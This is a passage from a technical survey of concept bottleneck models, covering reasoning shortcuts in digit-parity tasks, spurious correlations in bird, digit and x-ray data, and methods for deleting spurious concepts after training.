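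Joint reasoning shortcuts differ from the reasoning shortcuts in earlier work such as *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), where the model is given the label rule and learns only the concepts, without labels for them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driving. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that outputs "red light" whenever either one is present will always stop correctly. But if the same concepts are later used in an emergency vehicle, which may go through a red light when no pedestrians are on the road, the model will output "red light" and "no pedestrian" when a pedestrian is there, and the vehicle will drive on.

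### Two digits and a missing combination

In Bortolotti and colleagues' main example, the model takes a pair of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and predicts whether their sum is odd. The true concepts are the digits themselves. No training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one.

A model can fit the training data by replacing each digit with its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtracting the second parity from the first.

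| First digit | Second digit | In training | Correct answer | Difference of parities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Yes | Even (0) | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Yes | Even (0) | 0 |
| Odd | Even | Yes | Odd (1) | 1 |
| Even | Odd | No | Odd (1) | −1 |

The difference gives the right answer for every training pair but fails on every pair missing from training. A model that can only answer "odd" or "even" can use an equivalent rule, answering "odd" only when the first digit is odd and the second is even.

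Trained models do find this kind of solution. On the task with missing pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues found that a CBM with labels for only a fifth of the concepts used about two of the ten possible digit values. It classified 21% of the digits correctly, about what a model can achieve with only two digit values, yet its F1 score on the task label was 0.99. The researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest function that fits. Two values are enough for the task, so training does little to make the model distinguish a 3 from a 7.

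### Counting the shortcuts

Shortcuts exist even if every pair of digits occurs in training. With the four digits from 0 to 3, there are 64 shortcuts if the label rule is supplied and about 100,000 if the model learns it. Bortolotti and colleagues give these figures for digits from 0 to 4 in their text, but their detailed counts and a calculation by hand show that the correct range is 0 to 3.

With the rule supplied, the label stays correct if the concept predictor replaces every digit with one of the same parity, or every digit with one of the opposite parity. Each of the four digits has two possible replacements in either case, so there are $2 \times 2^4 = 32$ possible mappings. The predictor can also swap the two positions, which doubles the total to 64. One of these is the correct reading, and the other 63 are shortcuts.

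If the model also learns the rule, it must learn a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of learned digits. A concept predictor that outputs only two different digits uses just four entries. The other 12 can contain anything, so each such predictor works with $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ tables. Across all concept predictors, there are about 111,000 shortcuts. For the five digits from 0 to 4, there are about 360 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 116 million when it is learned.

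These totals exaggerate the difference, because most of the 111,000 shortcuts differ only in entries that the model never uses. Ignoring those entries leaves about 120 shortcuts, roughly twice the 63 for a supplied rule. But the gap widens with more digits. For eight, Bortolotti and colleagues estimate about 260,000 shortcuts with a supplied rule and 4.2 million with a learned one, again ignoring unused entries.

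None of these shortcuts causes a wrong label on new images of the same digits, because every pair already occurs in training. They matter when someone wants to read the concepts, correct them or use them for another task. Label accuracy is at risk in the case where some combinations are missing from training.

### When no shortcuts remain

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a CBM that fits perfectly must be the intended one, even without concept labels. They first assume that the true concepts can always be determined from the input, and the label from the true concepts. This assumption is stricter than requiring a complete concept set because it also rules out label noise.

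Their other assumption is that uncertainty about the concepts does not make the model more confident about the label. When the concept predictor is undecided between two combinations of concepts that lead to different labels, the label predictor must be less certain of its answer than it would be for the clearer of the two combinations alone.

A shortcut is deterministic if it always turns the same true concepts into the same learned ones. According to the theorem, if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every model that meets these assumptions and fits perfectly has the intended concepts and rule. This is useful because deterministic shortcuts can be counted, at least for small tasks, whereas there are infinitely many non-deterministic ones.

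The proof treats a vague concept predictor as a mixture of deterministic ones. If the intended predictor is the only one that fits, any other predictor in the mixture gets at least one training combination wrong. On that combination, the mixture is either wrong for some inputs or less than fully certain for all of them, so it can't fit perfectly.

Predicting the sum of two digits, instead of its parity, has no shortcuts. If the model gave the same value to 3 and 4, it would have to give the same answer for 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, so it must distinguish all ten digits. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on this task without concept labels and then matched its learned digits to the true ones. The concepts had an F1 score of 0.99, and the label rule, tested on true digits, scored 1.00. When they switched to parity, with all pairs still in training, the label F1 was 0.90, but the concepts scored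 0.09 and the rule 0.54.

The guarantee is more fragile than the first result suggests, because that CBM was trained with an extra term that encouraged it to use all its digit values. Without the term, its label F1 on the addition task was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. The theorem does not cover this case because the model's fit is not quite perfect.

Ordinary CBMs also don't automatically meet the assumption about vagueness. In a CBM trained on the addition task, the assumption held for 95% of the pairs of concept combinations with different sums, and the violations in the rest were tiny. But the label predictor in this analysis has separate weights for every combination of concepts. A bird model with 112 yes-or-no attributes would need over $10^{33}$ sets of weights, so real models use simpler label predictors that the analysis does not directly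 cover. For the knee x-rays, the assumption about the label also fails, because the findings don't fully determine the grade.

### What concept labels leave open

Concept labels can force $\alpha(g) = g$ directly, whereas the theorem does so indirectly. Bortolotti and colleagues' analysis requires labels for every combination of concepts to guarantee this for every input. Their digit models need less labeling because the same network classifies each digit separately. Every digit occurs somewhere in training, so a network that has learned them all can also classify an even digit followed by an odd one. Bird photographs are harder to divide this way. A CBM usually processes the crown and wings together, and Bader and colleagues' tests showed how often it fails to recognize a familiar crown color on an unfamiliar species.

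Even a perfect concept predictor does not settle the label rule. With ten digits, the rule has 100 entries. The training pairs determine 75 of them, and the 25 pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one remain open. Each of these entries can be "odd" or "even", so

$$2^{25} \approx 33.6 \text{ million}$$

rules fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is right. Adding more images of the same 75 pairs does not reduce this number, however accurately people label them.

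The same thing happens whenever concepts are strongly correlated in training. If two concepts always occur together, the label predictor can use either one or any mix of them, regardless of the true rule. In linear networks, this meant that weight could shift freely from one concept to the other. For example, if bone spurs and narrowing of the joint always occur together in the training x-rays, a model could grade them all correctly from the spurs alone. It would then misgrade a patient with spurs and a normal joint space.

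The remaining freedom depends on the label predictor. A linear rule that turns ten findings into a numerical grade has only 11 unknowns, ten weights and a constant. Eleven sufficiently different combinations of findings can determine all the unknowns, and therefore the grade for every combination. This helps only if the true rule is close to linear. Parity is not, so Bortolotti and colleagues gave their CBM a separate weight for each pair of digits, which means that training places no constraint on its predictions for the missing pairs. Their experiment is therefore a harsher test than most CBMs with linear label predictors would face.

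### The experiment with missing pairs

Bortolotti and colleagues trained this CBM on the three kinds of pair that occur in training and tested it on the missing kind. In some runs, they added concept labels. In others, they also trained the label predictor on combinations of true digits and their correct answers, without images. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs. "Rule" is the label predictor's score when it receives true digits.

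| Concept labels | True digit–answer pairs | Label, seen | Rule, seen | Label, unseen | Rule, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without concept labels, the model is wrong on almost every unseen pair, which is much worse than guessing and is what one would expect if it used the parity shortcut. Full concept labels raise the score to 0.40. The model can now presumably read the digits in the unseen pairs, but it has no evidence about which answer goes with them. The scores vary considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.14, as one would expect if the training data don't determine the answer.

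The meaning of the jump to 0.97 depends on which true pairs the label predictor was trained on. If they came only from the 75 combinations in the training data, this would be close to ordinary independent training, and the result would suggest that a CBM can generalize to the missing combinations. If they included the missing 25, the label predictor was trained on the answers, and the result would not be evidence of that ability.

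The paper does not settle this. According to an appendix, the researchers supplied all possible combinations for the digit-addition task. The appendix also gives the number of combinations as 100 for both addition and parity, but does not specify what they did in the parity runs with missing pairs. The formal definition of this kind of supervision uses only combinations that occur in the training data.

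The 0.97 result suggests that the supposedly missing combinations were in the training data. Without them, 33.6 million rules would have fitted equally well, and it is hard to see why training would have produced the right one so consistently.

The second row of the table is harder to explain on this interpretation. The sum of two digits is the same in either order, and the same network reads both digits. So a label predictor that knew all 100 answers and handled "odd, even" correctly should also have handled "even, odd", even with shortcut concepts. Yet it scored 0.01. It may not have learned all the answers, or the predicted digits may have been too vague for the argument to apply. Both are plausible in a model without concept labels, so the missing pairs were still probably included. If so, the experiment shows that a CBM can handle new combinations once someone has supplied the right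 answers for them, but it provides no evidence that concept labels alone would be enough.

The low rule score in the last row, 0.69, may reflect only a few mistakes. All 25 unseen pairs have odd sums. If the F1 score is an average over the answers "odd" and "even", a single wrong answer of "even" lowers it from 1.00 to 0.49. Two perfect runs and three with one mistake each would average 0.69.

### Remedies

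Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes: the label rule, the coverage of the training data, the functions the network can learn, and the training loss. Remedies address one or more of these causes. In models that learn their own label rule, concept labels and training on several tasks both help, but neither removes every joint shortcut.

Training on several tasks means predicting several labels from the same concepts, unlike the multitask model discussed earlier, which predicts concepts and label side by side. Each new label rules out shortcuts that worked only for the others. If a model has to predict both the sum of two digits and its parity, it can no longer reduce the digits to two values. But extra labels don't make up for combinations missing from the training data. A model trained on both labels without any "even, odd" pairs would have to tell all ten digits apart,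 but could still give any answer for those pairs. It can also be hard to find enough different tasks that depend on the same concepts.

Other remedies need no extra labels. One requires the model to reconstruct the input from its concepts, which it can't do if it treats all odd digits as the same. Another is the training term that spreads predictions over all available concept values. A third, contrastive learning, trains the model to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, such as cropped or blurred ones, and different outputs for different images.

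Bortolotti and colleagues tried all three remedies, separately and together, on the parity task with every pair in training. Concept labels improved both the concepts and the label rule, but adding these remedies improved neither any further. Contrastive learning stopped the model from merging different digits, but this was not enough to give the digits the right meaning.

Another approach is to restrict the label predictor. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, let an expert specify which concepts may influence one another and which may influence the label, and build only those connections into the network. This removes rules that use the wrong concepts but does not specify how to combine the right ones, so it would not help with the digits, because both affect the label. Takemura and colleagues (2026) study when a set of logical constraints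 leaves only the intended concepts, and how much computation it takes to check this.

The most direct remedy for missing combinations is to give the label predictor the correct labels for them. This requires no new images, because a radiologist can grade a list of findings even if no patient in the dataset has that combination. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 possible combinations, so grading them all would be tedious but possible.

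When concepts can combine in many ways, an expert can label only a sample of the combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues tried this with computer-generated scenes of two to four objects, each with a shape, color, material and size. They supplied correct labels for at most 500 of the about 86 million possible combinations. The rule the model learned for assigning labels did not generalize to the rest.

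## When does concept supervision pass a spurious correlation on to the label?

A CBM can rely on a spurious correlation even when its training data contain plenty of exceptions to it. The concept predictor may learn a cue that accompanies a concept, so that it predicts webbed feet whenever an image shows water. Or the label predictor may rely on a concept that only accompanies the label, such as "water background" for waterbirds. This can happen only if an annotator or a language model has put such a concept on the list, so the choice of concepts also affects whether the CBM relies on the correlation.

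Replacing predicted concepts with their true values helps to tell whether the concept predictor or the label predictor is at fault. If the concept predictor predicted webbed feet because the image showed water, supplying the true value for the feet corrects the label. If the label predictor relies on the concept "water background", correcting that concept doesn't help, because even its true value leads to the wrong label.

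### One concept standing in for another

The cue that accompanies a concept is often another concept on the list. Birds with a blue forehead usually have a blue crown too, so a network can report both after finding either. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested this with 10,000 computer-generated images of two to four shapes each. Their networks had to report which of six shapes were present. The researchers varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together in training, then tested the networks on images where they were uncorrelated.

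The networks detected the torus equally well at every level of correlation. Their accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. If each shape appears in half of the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that about 500 of the 10,000 images contain only one of the two shapes. A few hundred such images were therefore barely enough for the networks to learn to tell two quite distinct shapes apart.

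After training on images where the torus and icosphere always appeared together, the network's accuracy on the test images was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. A detector that reported an icosphere whenever it found a torus would be right about 44% of the time, assuming that the shapes in an image are all different and that images with two, three and four shapes are equally common. So the icosphere detector had apparently learned to detect the torus. Other pairs gave more even results. After training on spheres and cylinders that always appeared together, the network scored 71.7% on spheres and 70.9% on cylinders, as if each detector had learned a mixture of the two.

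Heidemann and colleagues did not train a label predictor, but their results imply that if the label depends on the icosphere, a CBM with the correct label rule will still be wrong more than half the time once the correlation disappears.

Real datasets contain fewer extreme correlations between concepts. Among the 5,095 pairs of bird attributes that could be evaluated, only 119 had a correlation above 0.6. For those pairs, the concept predictor was less accurate on photographs that showed just one of the two attributes. The effect was clearer on German traffic signs, where the digits 1 and 2 appear together on the 120 speed limit sign. Erasing the 1 from a sign hardly changed the prediction for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both predictions.

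They suggest training a separate network for each concept and giving extra weight to images that contain only one of two correlated concepts. Separate networks alone are unlikely to be enough, because in Bader and colleagues' tests with altered birds, the CBM with a separate network per concept almost never detected an attribute on a species that normally lacks it.

Concept predictors may also use the wrong part of the image. Heidemann and colleagues' bird model still predicted the color, length and shape of a bill they had erased. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* that changes outside a concept's region can alter the prediction for that concept, even when the training data contain no shortcut. Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe similar findings in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*.

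Correlation between concepts can help a model predict the label. On synthetic data in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), correcting some concepts raised label accuracy more when the concepts were strongly correlated. A model that has learned which concepts go together can use a corrected one to make up for others it got wrong, as long as the correlation lasts.

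### Cues in the concept labels themselves

A spurious cue can also influence the people who label the concepts. The concept predictor then learns the cue because it can't reproduce the annotators' answers without it.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, looked for this in the bird data. They predicted the workers' answers for all 312 attributes, first from the photograph and then from the species alone, using the average answer for that species. For 112 attributes, the predictions from the photograph were more accurate. (Koh and colleagues also kept 112 attributes, but this is a coincidence.) This could have innocent explanations, such as differences between males and females of a species. But the largest gaps all involved colors, such as a green back or an orange upper tail, and the color of the surroundings can easily affect how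 a worker sees these. One worker was certain that a pelagic cormorant in a greenish picture had a green back and a green tail, though the average answers for that species, on a scale from 0 to 1, were only 0.12 for the back and 0.07 for the tail.

To remove such effects, Bahadori and Heckerman treat a recorded concept $c$ as the sum of a part that depends on the label $y$, a part that depends on a hidden influence $u$, such as the light, and random noise:

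$$c = f(y) + h(u) + \epsilon.$$

They then replace each answer with the average for its species. If the noise averages to zero, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid y] = f(y) + \mathbb{E}[h(u) \mid y].$$

When the hidden influence is independent of the species, the last term is the same for every bird, so it shifts all the averages by the same constant and carries no information. A concept predictor trained on these averages gave the cormorant 0.11 for a green back. The share of test photographs whose species was among the model's five best guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. In simulations, more training data did not remove the original bias, because the extra examples contained the same error.

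This remedy depends on $u$ and $y$ being independent. If cormorants usually sit on green water, the average answer for cormorants will still be too green. In TravelingBirds, averaging would remove none of the scene's influence, because the averages are class-level concept labels with graded values, and the scene alone can predict them. Averaging helps against cues that affect individual photographs at random, but these do less damage under distribution shift than cues linked to the label.

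### An accurate detector for the wrong concept

Even if the annotators are always right and the concept predictor uses the correct evidence for every concept, the label predictor can learn to rely on a spurious concept simply because the model detects it more reliably.

In a hypothetical example, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common. Waterbirds always have webbed feet and landbirds never do, so "webbed feet" is a core concept that always matches the label. Feet are small and often hidden, so the model detects this concept correctly only 85% of the time. The other concept, "water background", matches the label in 95% of training photographs, and the model detects it correctly 99% of the time. All errors are independent.

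The detected background agrees with the label if both the background and its detection are as expected, or if both are not:

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.941.$$

The detected feet indicate the correct label with probability 0.85. The background is right and the feet are wrong in $0.941 \times 0.15 \approx 14.1\%$ of all photographs, while the feet are right and the background is wrong in $0.85 \times 0.059 \approx 5.0\%$. When the two detections point to different labels, the background is therefore right almost three times as often as the feet. A label predictor trained on predicted concepts learns to always follow the background and ignore the feet.

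If the background later agrees with the label in only 5% of photographs, the same rule is right in

$$0.05 \times 0.99 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 5.9\%$$

of them. A label predictor trained on true concepts instead finds that webbed feet explain every label, including the 5% of birds on the "wrong" background. It follows the feet, and its accuracy depends only on how well the model detects them.

| Label predictor trained on | Background agrees in 95% | Background agrees in 5% | Agrees in 5%, all concepts corrected |
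|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts | 94.1% | 5.9% | 5% |
| True concepts | 85% | 85% | 100% |

Better detection of the spurious concept can make this failure worse. If the model detects the background correctly with probability $q$, the detected background agrees with the label in a fraction $0.05 + 0.9q$ of the training photographs. This exceeds the 0.85 for detected feet only when $q$ is above about 0.889. With $q = 0.88$, a label predictor trained on predicted concepts relies on the feet and scores 85% both before and after the shift. Raising $q$ to 0.99 increases the average concept accuracy from 86.5% to 92% and the label accuracy on ordinary test data from 85% to 94.1%. A developer would probably count that as progress, but accuracy after the shift falls from 85% to 5.9%. Improving the detection of webbed feet can reverse this drop, because the label predictor switches to the feet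 once their detection accuracy passes 94.1%.

This example runs against the usual argument for sequential training, which is that the label predictor should learn from the kind of input it will receive. In Skirzyński and colleagues' test with drawings of robots, a label predictor trained on true concepts relied on knees that the concept predictor could hardly detect, which lowered its accuracy. Here, ignoring detection errors in the same way protects the model, but makes it nine percentage points less accurate for as long as the correlation holds.

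Training on true concepts can't help when the cue is missing from the concept list. When Koh and colleagues and Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used a scene or color behind the bird as the cue, independent and sequential CBMs performed almost equally after the shift. Neither type of CBM had a background concept, so the background must have hurt label predictions through the predicted bird concepts.

The protection also requires accurate concept labels. In practice the "true" concepts are annotators' answers, and the workers who labeled the birds often got them wrong. If annotators record webbed feet correctly for only 90% of the birds but always record the background correctly, the recorded background (95%) again predicts the label better than the recorded feet. Independent training then produces the same rule as sequential training, and the same 5.9% after the shift.

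Real CBMs differ from this example in ways that can make the failure less severe. A soft CBM also gives the label predictor a measure of how certain each detection is. Suppose that the 85% detection accuracy for webbed feet is an average of 99% on clear photographs and 71% on unclear ones, with equal numbers of each. A label predictor that weighs the scores correctly will use the feet on the clear photographs and the background on the unclear ones. Its accuracy is then about 97% before the shift and 52% after it. Having more core concepts also helps. If three concepts each equal the label and are each detected correctly 85% of the time, the best rule overrides the background whenever all three contradict it, and accuracy after the shift is about 64%. This improvement requires the errors to be independent, but concept predictors tend to make several mistakes on the same photograph.

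A label for the spurious concept makes the problem easy to find, because a developer can pick out the held-out photographs in which the background doesn't match the kind of bird. On these photographs, the label predictor trained on predicted concepts is right 1% of the time, compared with 85% for the one trained on true concepts. A standard model may fail in the same way, but someone would first have to label the backgrounds to check.

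### Colored digits

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the concept predictor fails and the label predictor relies on a spurious correlation. The models classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, the digit and its color. In training, odd digits were green and even digits were red or blue. At test time the colors were reversed, so even digits were green.

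The researchers compared several ordinary concept models with their own, the C²BM, which arranges the concepts and the label in a causal graph. Arrows run from causes to effects, and the model computes each variable only from its direct causes. To build the graph, an algorithm first searches the data for links. If the data don't show which way a link runs, the researchers use a language model to judge whether either variable affects the other, and the link is removed if neither does. On the colored digits, the algorithm linked color to parity, and the language model correctly removed that link.

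Even without a direct connection from color to the label, the C²BM failed on the reversed colors. So did all the other models, because the concept predictors had also learned the association between digits and colors. When the researchers replaced the predicted digit with the true one, the C²BM's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model they tested. In the other concept models, color was still connected directly to the label.

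Correcting the color had no effect on any model. This is weak evidence of the learned bias, although De Felice and colleagues see it as a sign of it. Color is easy to detect, so the predicted color was probably already right, and correcting it would then change nothing whether or not the label depends on color.

A simple calculation shows why a CBM may still rely on color even when it has the correct digit. A linear label predictor trained on the true digit and color has a separate weight for each of the ten digits and three colors. Half of the training images are green, but only about a tenth show each digit. If all the weights start at zero, the first training step changes the weight for green five times as much as the weight for a digit, and the weights for red and blue two and a half times as much. Color and digit both fit every training example, so no later example corrects this imbalance.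 In the solution that training converges to, color still outweighs the digit, so the model labels a green 4 odd even though it is given the correct digit.

Training on true concepts protected the waterbird model because 5% of the birds were exceptions. The colored digits have no exceptions, so the data fit more than one label rule, as they did for the missing digit pairs in Bortolotti and colleagues' parity task. The ordinary concept models in this experiment did see some true concept values during training, since the researchers substituted them at random with a probability of 25%. But without exceptions, a model cannot learn from true values that the color is irrelevant.

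The C²BM's 90% also needs explaining, because anyone who knows the digit can get the parity right every time. The likely reason is that the image can still affect the label without passing through the concepts. A C²BM computes the value of a variable $V_i$ from its direct causes $V_j$ as

$$V_i = \sum_j \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j,$$

where a separate network calculates the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ from the image $x$. Deleting the arrow from color to parity removes the color concept from the sum, but the weights can still depend on the green pixels.

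In another of their experiments, on a small simulated medical dataset, they removed every concept except whether the patient smokes. A linear CBM's accuracy in predicting shortness of breath fell from 71.2% to 56.0%, while the C²BM's fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%. Much of the missing information evidently reached the label through the weights. This helps when concepts are missing, but it weakens the guarantee that a causal graph seems to offer.

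### How a spurious concept gets onto the list

The usual concept lists for the knee x-rays contain findings in the joint and no clinic markers, and those for the bird photographs contain attributes of the bird and no scenery. Automatic lists are less selective. The concept bank that did so badly in Choi and colleagues' Waterbirds test gave the label predictor few concepts other than scenery.

Asking a language model for concepts can make this worse, depending on the prompt. To find concepts for detecting a collapsed lung, De Felice and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the features that matter most in recognizing it and for the variables most likely to be associated with its presence or absence. A chest drain, the spurious cue mentioned earlier, fits the second request because doctors use one to treat a collapsed lung.

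Their filters would not necessarily catch such a concept, because they test whether a concept is usable, not whether its link with the label will last. They discard names longer than 50 characters, names too similar to the label or to another concept, and concepts that match none of the training images well enough. A chest drain could pass all of these tests, since it has a short, distinctive name and is visible in many x-rays.

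The causal graph provides a second check, because a C²BM uses only concepts that directly or indirectly cause the label. A correct graph would exclude a drain, which is a consequence of the collapsed lung. But it would also exclude the signs that radiologists look for, since they are consequences of the disease too. Whether a concept is a cause or an effect therefore does not determine whether it is spurious. For a diagnosis, it is better to ask whether the concept would still accompany the disease in another clinic or before treatment.

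Language models also vary in how well they judge causal links. De Felice and colleagues tested their procedure on networks with known structure, counting the links that were missing, superfluous or pointed the wrong way. In a network of cell-signaling molecules with 17 true links, the language model reduced mistakes from 17 to 7, using documents on the subject. In a network for forecasting hail, with 66 true links, the number of mistakes stayed at 22. In a later comparison, using GPT-5 reduced the mistakes in the cell-signaling network to about three but left the hail network practically unchanged. Both tasks are far harder than knowing that color does not affect parity.

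Scoring concepts separately in each region of an image limits the damage from scenery concepts, even if the concept list is imperfect. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* uses an automatically generated list and scores concepts this way, so water in one region can't directly raise the score for webbed feet in another. On Waterbirds, its model reached 72.0% worst-group accuracy, versus 65.1% for the best other concept model in the comparison. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.4% on generated pictures of dogs, where 90% of companion dogs in the training set appeared in snow and 90% of working dogs in a jungle.

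The label predictor can still give weight to the regions that contain only water or snow, which may be why more than a quarter of the birds in the worst Waterbirds group remain misclassified. Some methods that balance training across groups, without using concepts, do better on that group. Because a CBM's concepts are named, a person can repair the model more directly by finding the weight on "water background" and deleting it.

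## Can a spurious concept be removed after training?

Deleting a spurious concept is easy, but in many tests it made the model less accurate. In a CBM with a linear label predictor, each class has one weight per concept, so a person who sees that "cat" counts toward "bed" can set that weight to zero. This takes seconds and, unlike the adaptation method of Choi and colleagues, requires no images from the new setting. The effect on accuracy depends on what else the label predictor has learned.

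### The original pruning tests

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested concept deletion on ten distribution shifts built from MetaShift. In one, every training photograph of a table included a dog, but no test photograph of a table did. Setting the spurious concept's weight to zero raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%.

They then also rescaled the remaining positive weights of the affected class, so that their sum stayed the same. If $P$ is the set of deleted concepts and $R$ the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

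$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{j \in P} w_j}{\sum_{j \in R} w_j}\right).$$

If a model's weights for the class "table" are 0.6 on "dog", 0.3 on "wood" and 0.1 on "chair", deleting "dog" and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 gives 0.75 for "wood" and 0.25 for "chair". Without rescaling, a class that loses a large weight is at a disadvantage against all the others. Deletion with rescaling raised accuracy to 75.0%, and most of the improvement came from the rescaling. Retraining on photographs from the test setting raised accuracy to 85.9%, about twice the gain from deletion with rescaling.

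Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to choose which concepts to delete. For each of nine shifts, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy. On average, they deleted between three and four concepts and took about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%.

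A 2024 replication by Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, did not find these gains. Deleting the known spurious concept left accuracy at 86.4%, with or without rescaling. When people chose which concepts to delete, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3%, slightly below the 74.1% for random deletion. Before any editing, the replicated models were much more accurate than the original ones, so the spurious concepts were probably reducing their accuracy less.

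### Why nothing was left to recognize the beds

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* repeats the MetaShift test with two label predictors, a linear one and one that replaces each weight with a curve. The curve is learned from an ensemble of decision trees and shows how much a concept contributes at each level of its score. In one of the six shifts, the models had to tell beds from airplanes, cars, cows and keyboards. Beds appeared mostly with cats in training and with dogs at test time.

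| Accuracy | Linear, before | Linear, "cat" or other cue deleted | Curves, before | Curves, "cat" or other cue deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds, cats to dogs | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |
| All classes, same shift | 90.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Average over six shifts | 85.0% | 78.1% | 84.8% | 83.1% |

After deletion, the curves are 5.0 percentage points ahead on average, but only because deletion lowers their accuracy less. Deletion raised accuracy in one of the twelve tests (two label predictors under six shifts each), by 0.4 points.

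The paper concludes that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut. That can't be the whole explanation, because before the deletion the model recognized 78% of the beds in photographs with dogs. If the "cat" score had been zero in those photographs, removing its weight would have changed nothing. The score was evidently helping the model recognize beds without cats, perhaps because a dog also gets a fairly high "cat" score. Deleting the concept removed that evidence, and the model had no other strong evidence for beds.

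The training penalty helps explain why. To keep the model readable, training penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which leaves about ten concepts per class. Suppose that the "cat" score is 0.8 higher in training photographs of beds than in the others, and the "pillow" score is 0.4 higher. To put beds 4 points ahead, the model needs a weight of 5 on "cat" or 10 on "pillow". Using "cat" incurs half the penalty, so the model uses it and leaves "pillow" at zero, although "pillow" would have worked too. Rescaling the weights can't restore "pillow", because any multiple of zero is zero.

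The curves are typically flat at low scores, rise sharply around some threshold and then level off. A low "cat" score therefore adds almost nothing, which may be why deleting the "cat" curve did little harm to predictions for beds without cats.

On Waterbirds, deleting all background concepts failed with both label predictors. The linear model's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 50.0%, no better than guessing. Deletion mostly made the model with curves answer "landbird" more often. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 97.7% on landbirds over water, but fell from 89.3% to 36.1% on waterbirds over water and from 34.9% to 11.7% on waterbirds over land. Only the retraining with bird concepts described earlier helped both groups with unusual backgrounds.

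Removing a spurious concept is safer when no label predictor has been trained on the biased data. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image features into 50 concepts, removes those tied to backgrounds and compares what remains with the class names. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. On wildlife camera photographs, accuracy roughly tripled, from 6.2% to 18.8%, but remained poor.

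A more recent design makes rescaling part of the model. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, merge correlated concepts into a few nodes before predicting the label. With concept scores $z_j$ between 0 and 1, the value of a node is

$$\sum_j a_j z_j + \sum_{j<l}\left[b_{jl}\min(z_j,z_l) + c_{jl}\max(z_j,z_l)\right],$$

where all the weights are at least zero and sum to one. A minimum is high only if both concepts are present, and a maximum is high if either is. Deleting a concept sets every weight that involves it to zero, including those it shares with other concepts, and rescales the rest to sum to one again. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that this does about as well on standard bias tests as methods that need retraining or a label for each image's group. The rescaling still needs something to work with. If a node contains only "sea", "lake" and "harbor", deleting all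 three leaves it empty.

### Turning deletions into new training weights

Retraining lets a model replace a deleted concept, but if the data is still biased, the replacement may also be spurious. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) shows this for a post hoc CBM on Waterbirds. The concepts the model relied on most to identify waterbirds included "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake". After people deleted such concepts, ordinary retraining introduced "water". For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reduces the computation needed for such retraining by estimating how the model's parameters would change without the deleted concepts, but an accurate estimate would reproduce any new shortcuts that retraining would introduce.

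In Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, an expert reviews the concepts and marks the spurious ones. The method then automatically sets their weights to zero and uses these deletions to change the training data.

CBDebug records the scores $v_i$ of the marked concepts for every training image $i$, which gives a rough description of its background without any new labels. It then makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels $y_i$, so that scores and labels are no longer related. A classifier learns to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If it gives a pair the probability $\eta(y_i, v_i)$ of being shuffled, the image receives the weight

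$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}.$$

With a perfect classifier, this equals $P(y)P(v)/P(y,v)$, which is large when a combination of label and background is rarer than it would be if the two were unrelated. The table shows the average weights from one person's choices on Waterbirds. The last column gives the weights from the same formula when the true backgrounds are known.

| Training photographs | Number | Average weight in CBDebug | Weight with known backgrounds |
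|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
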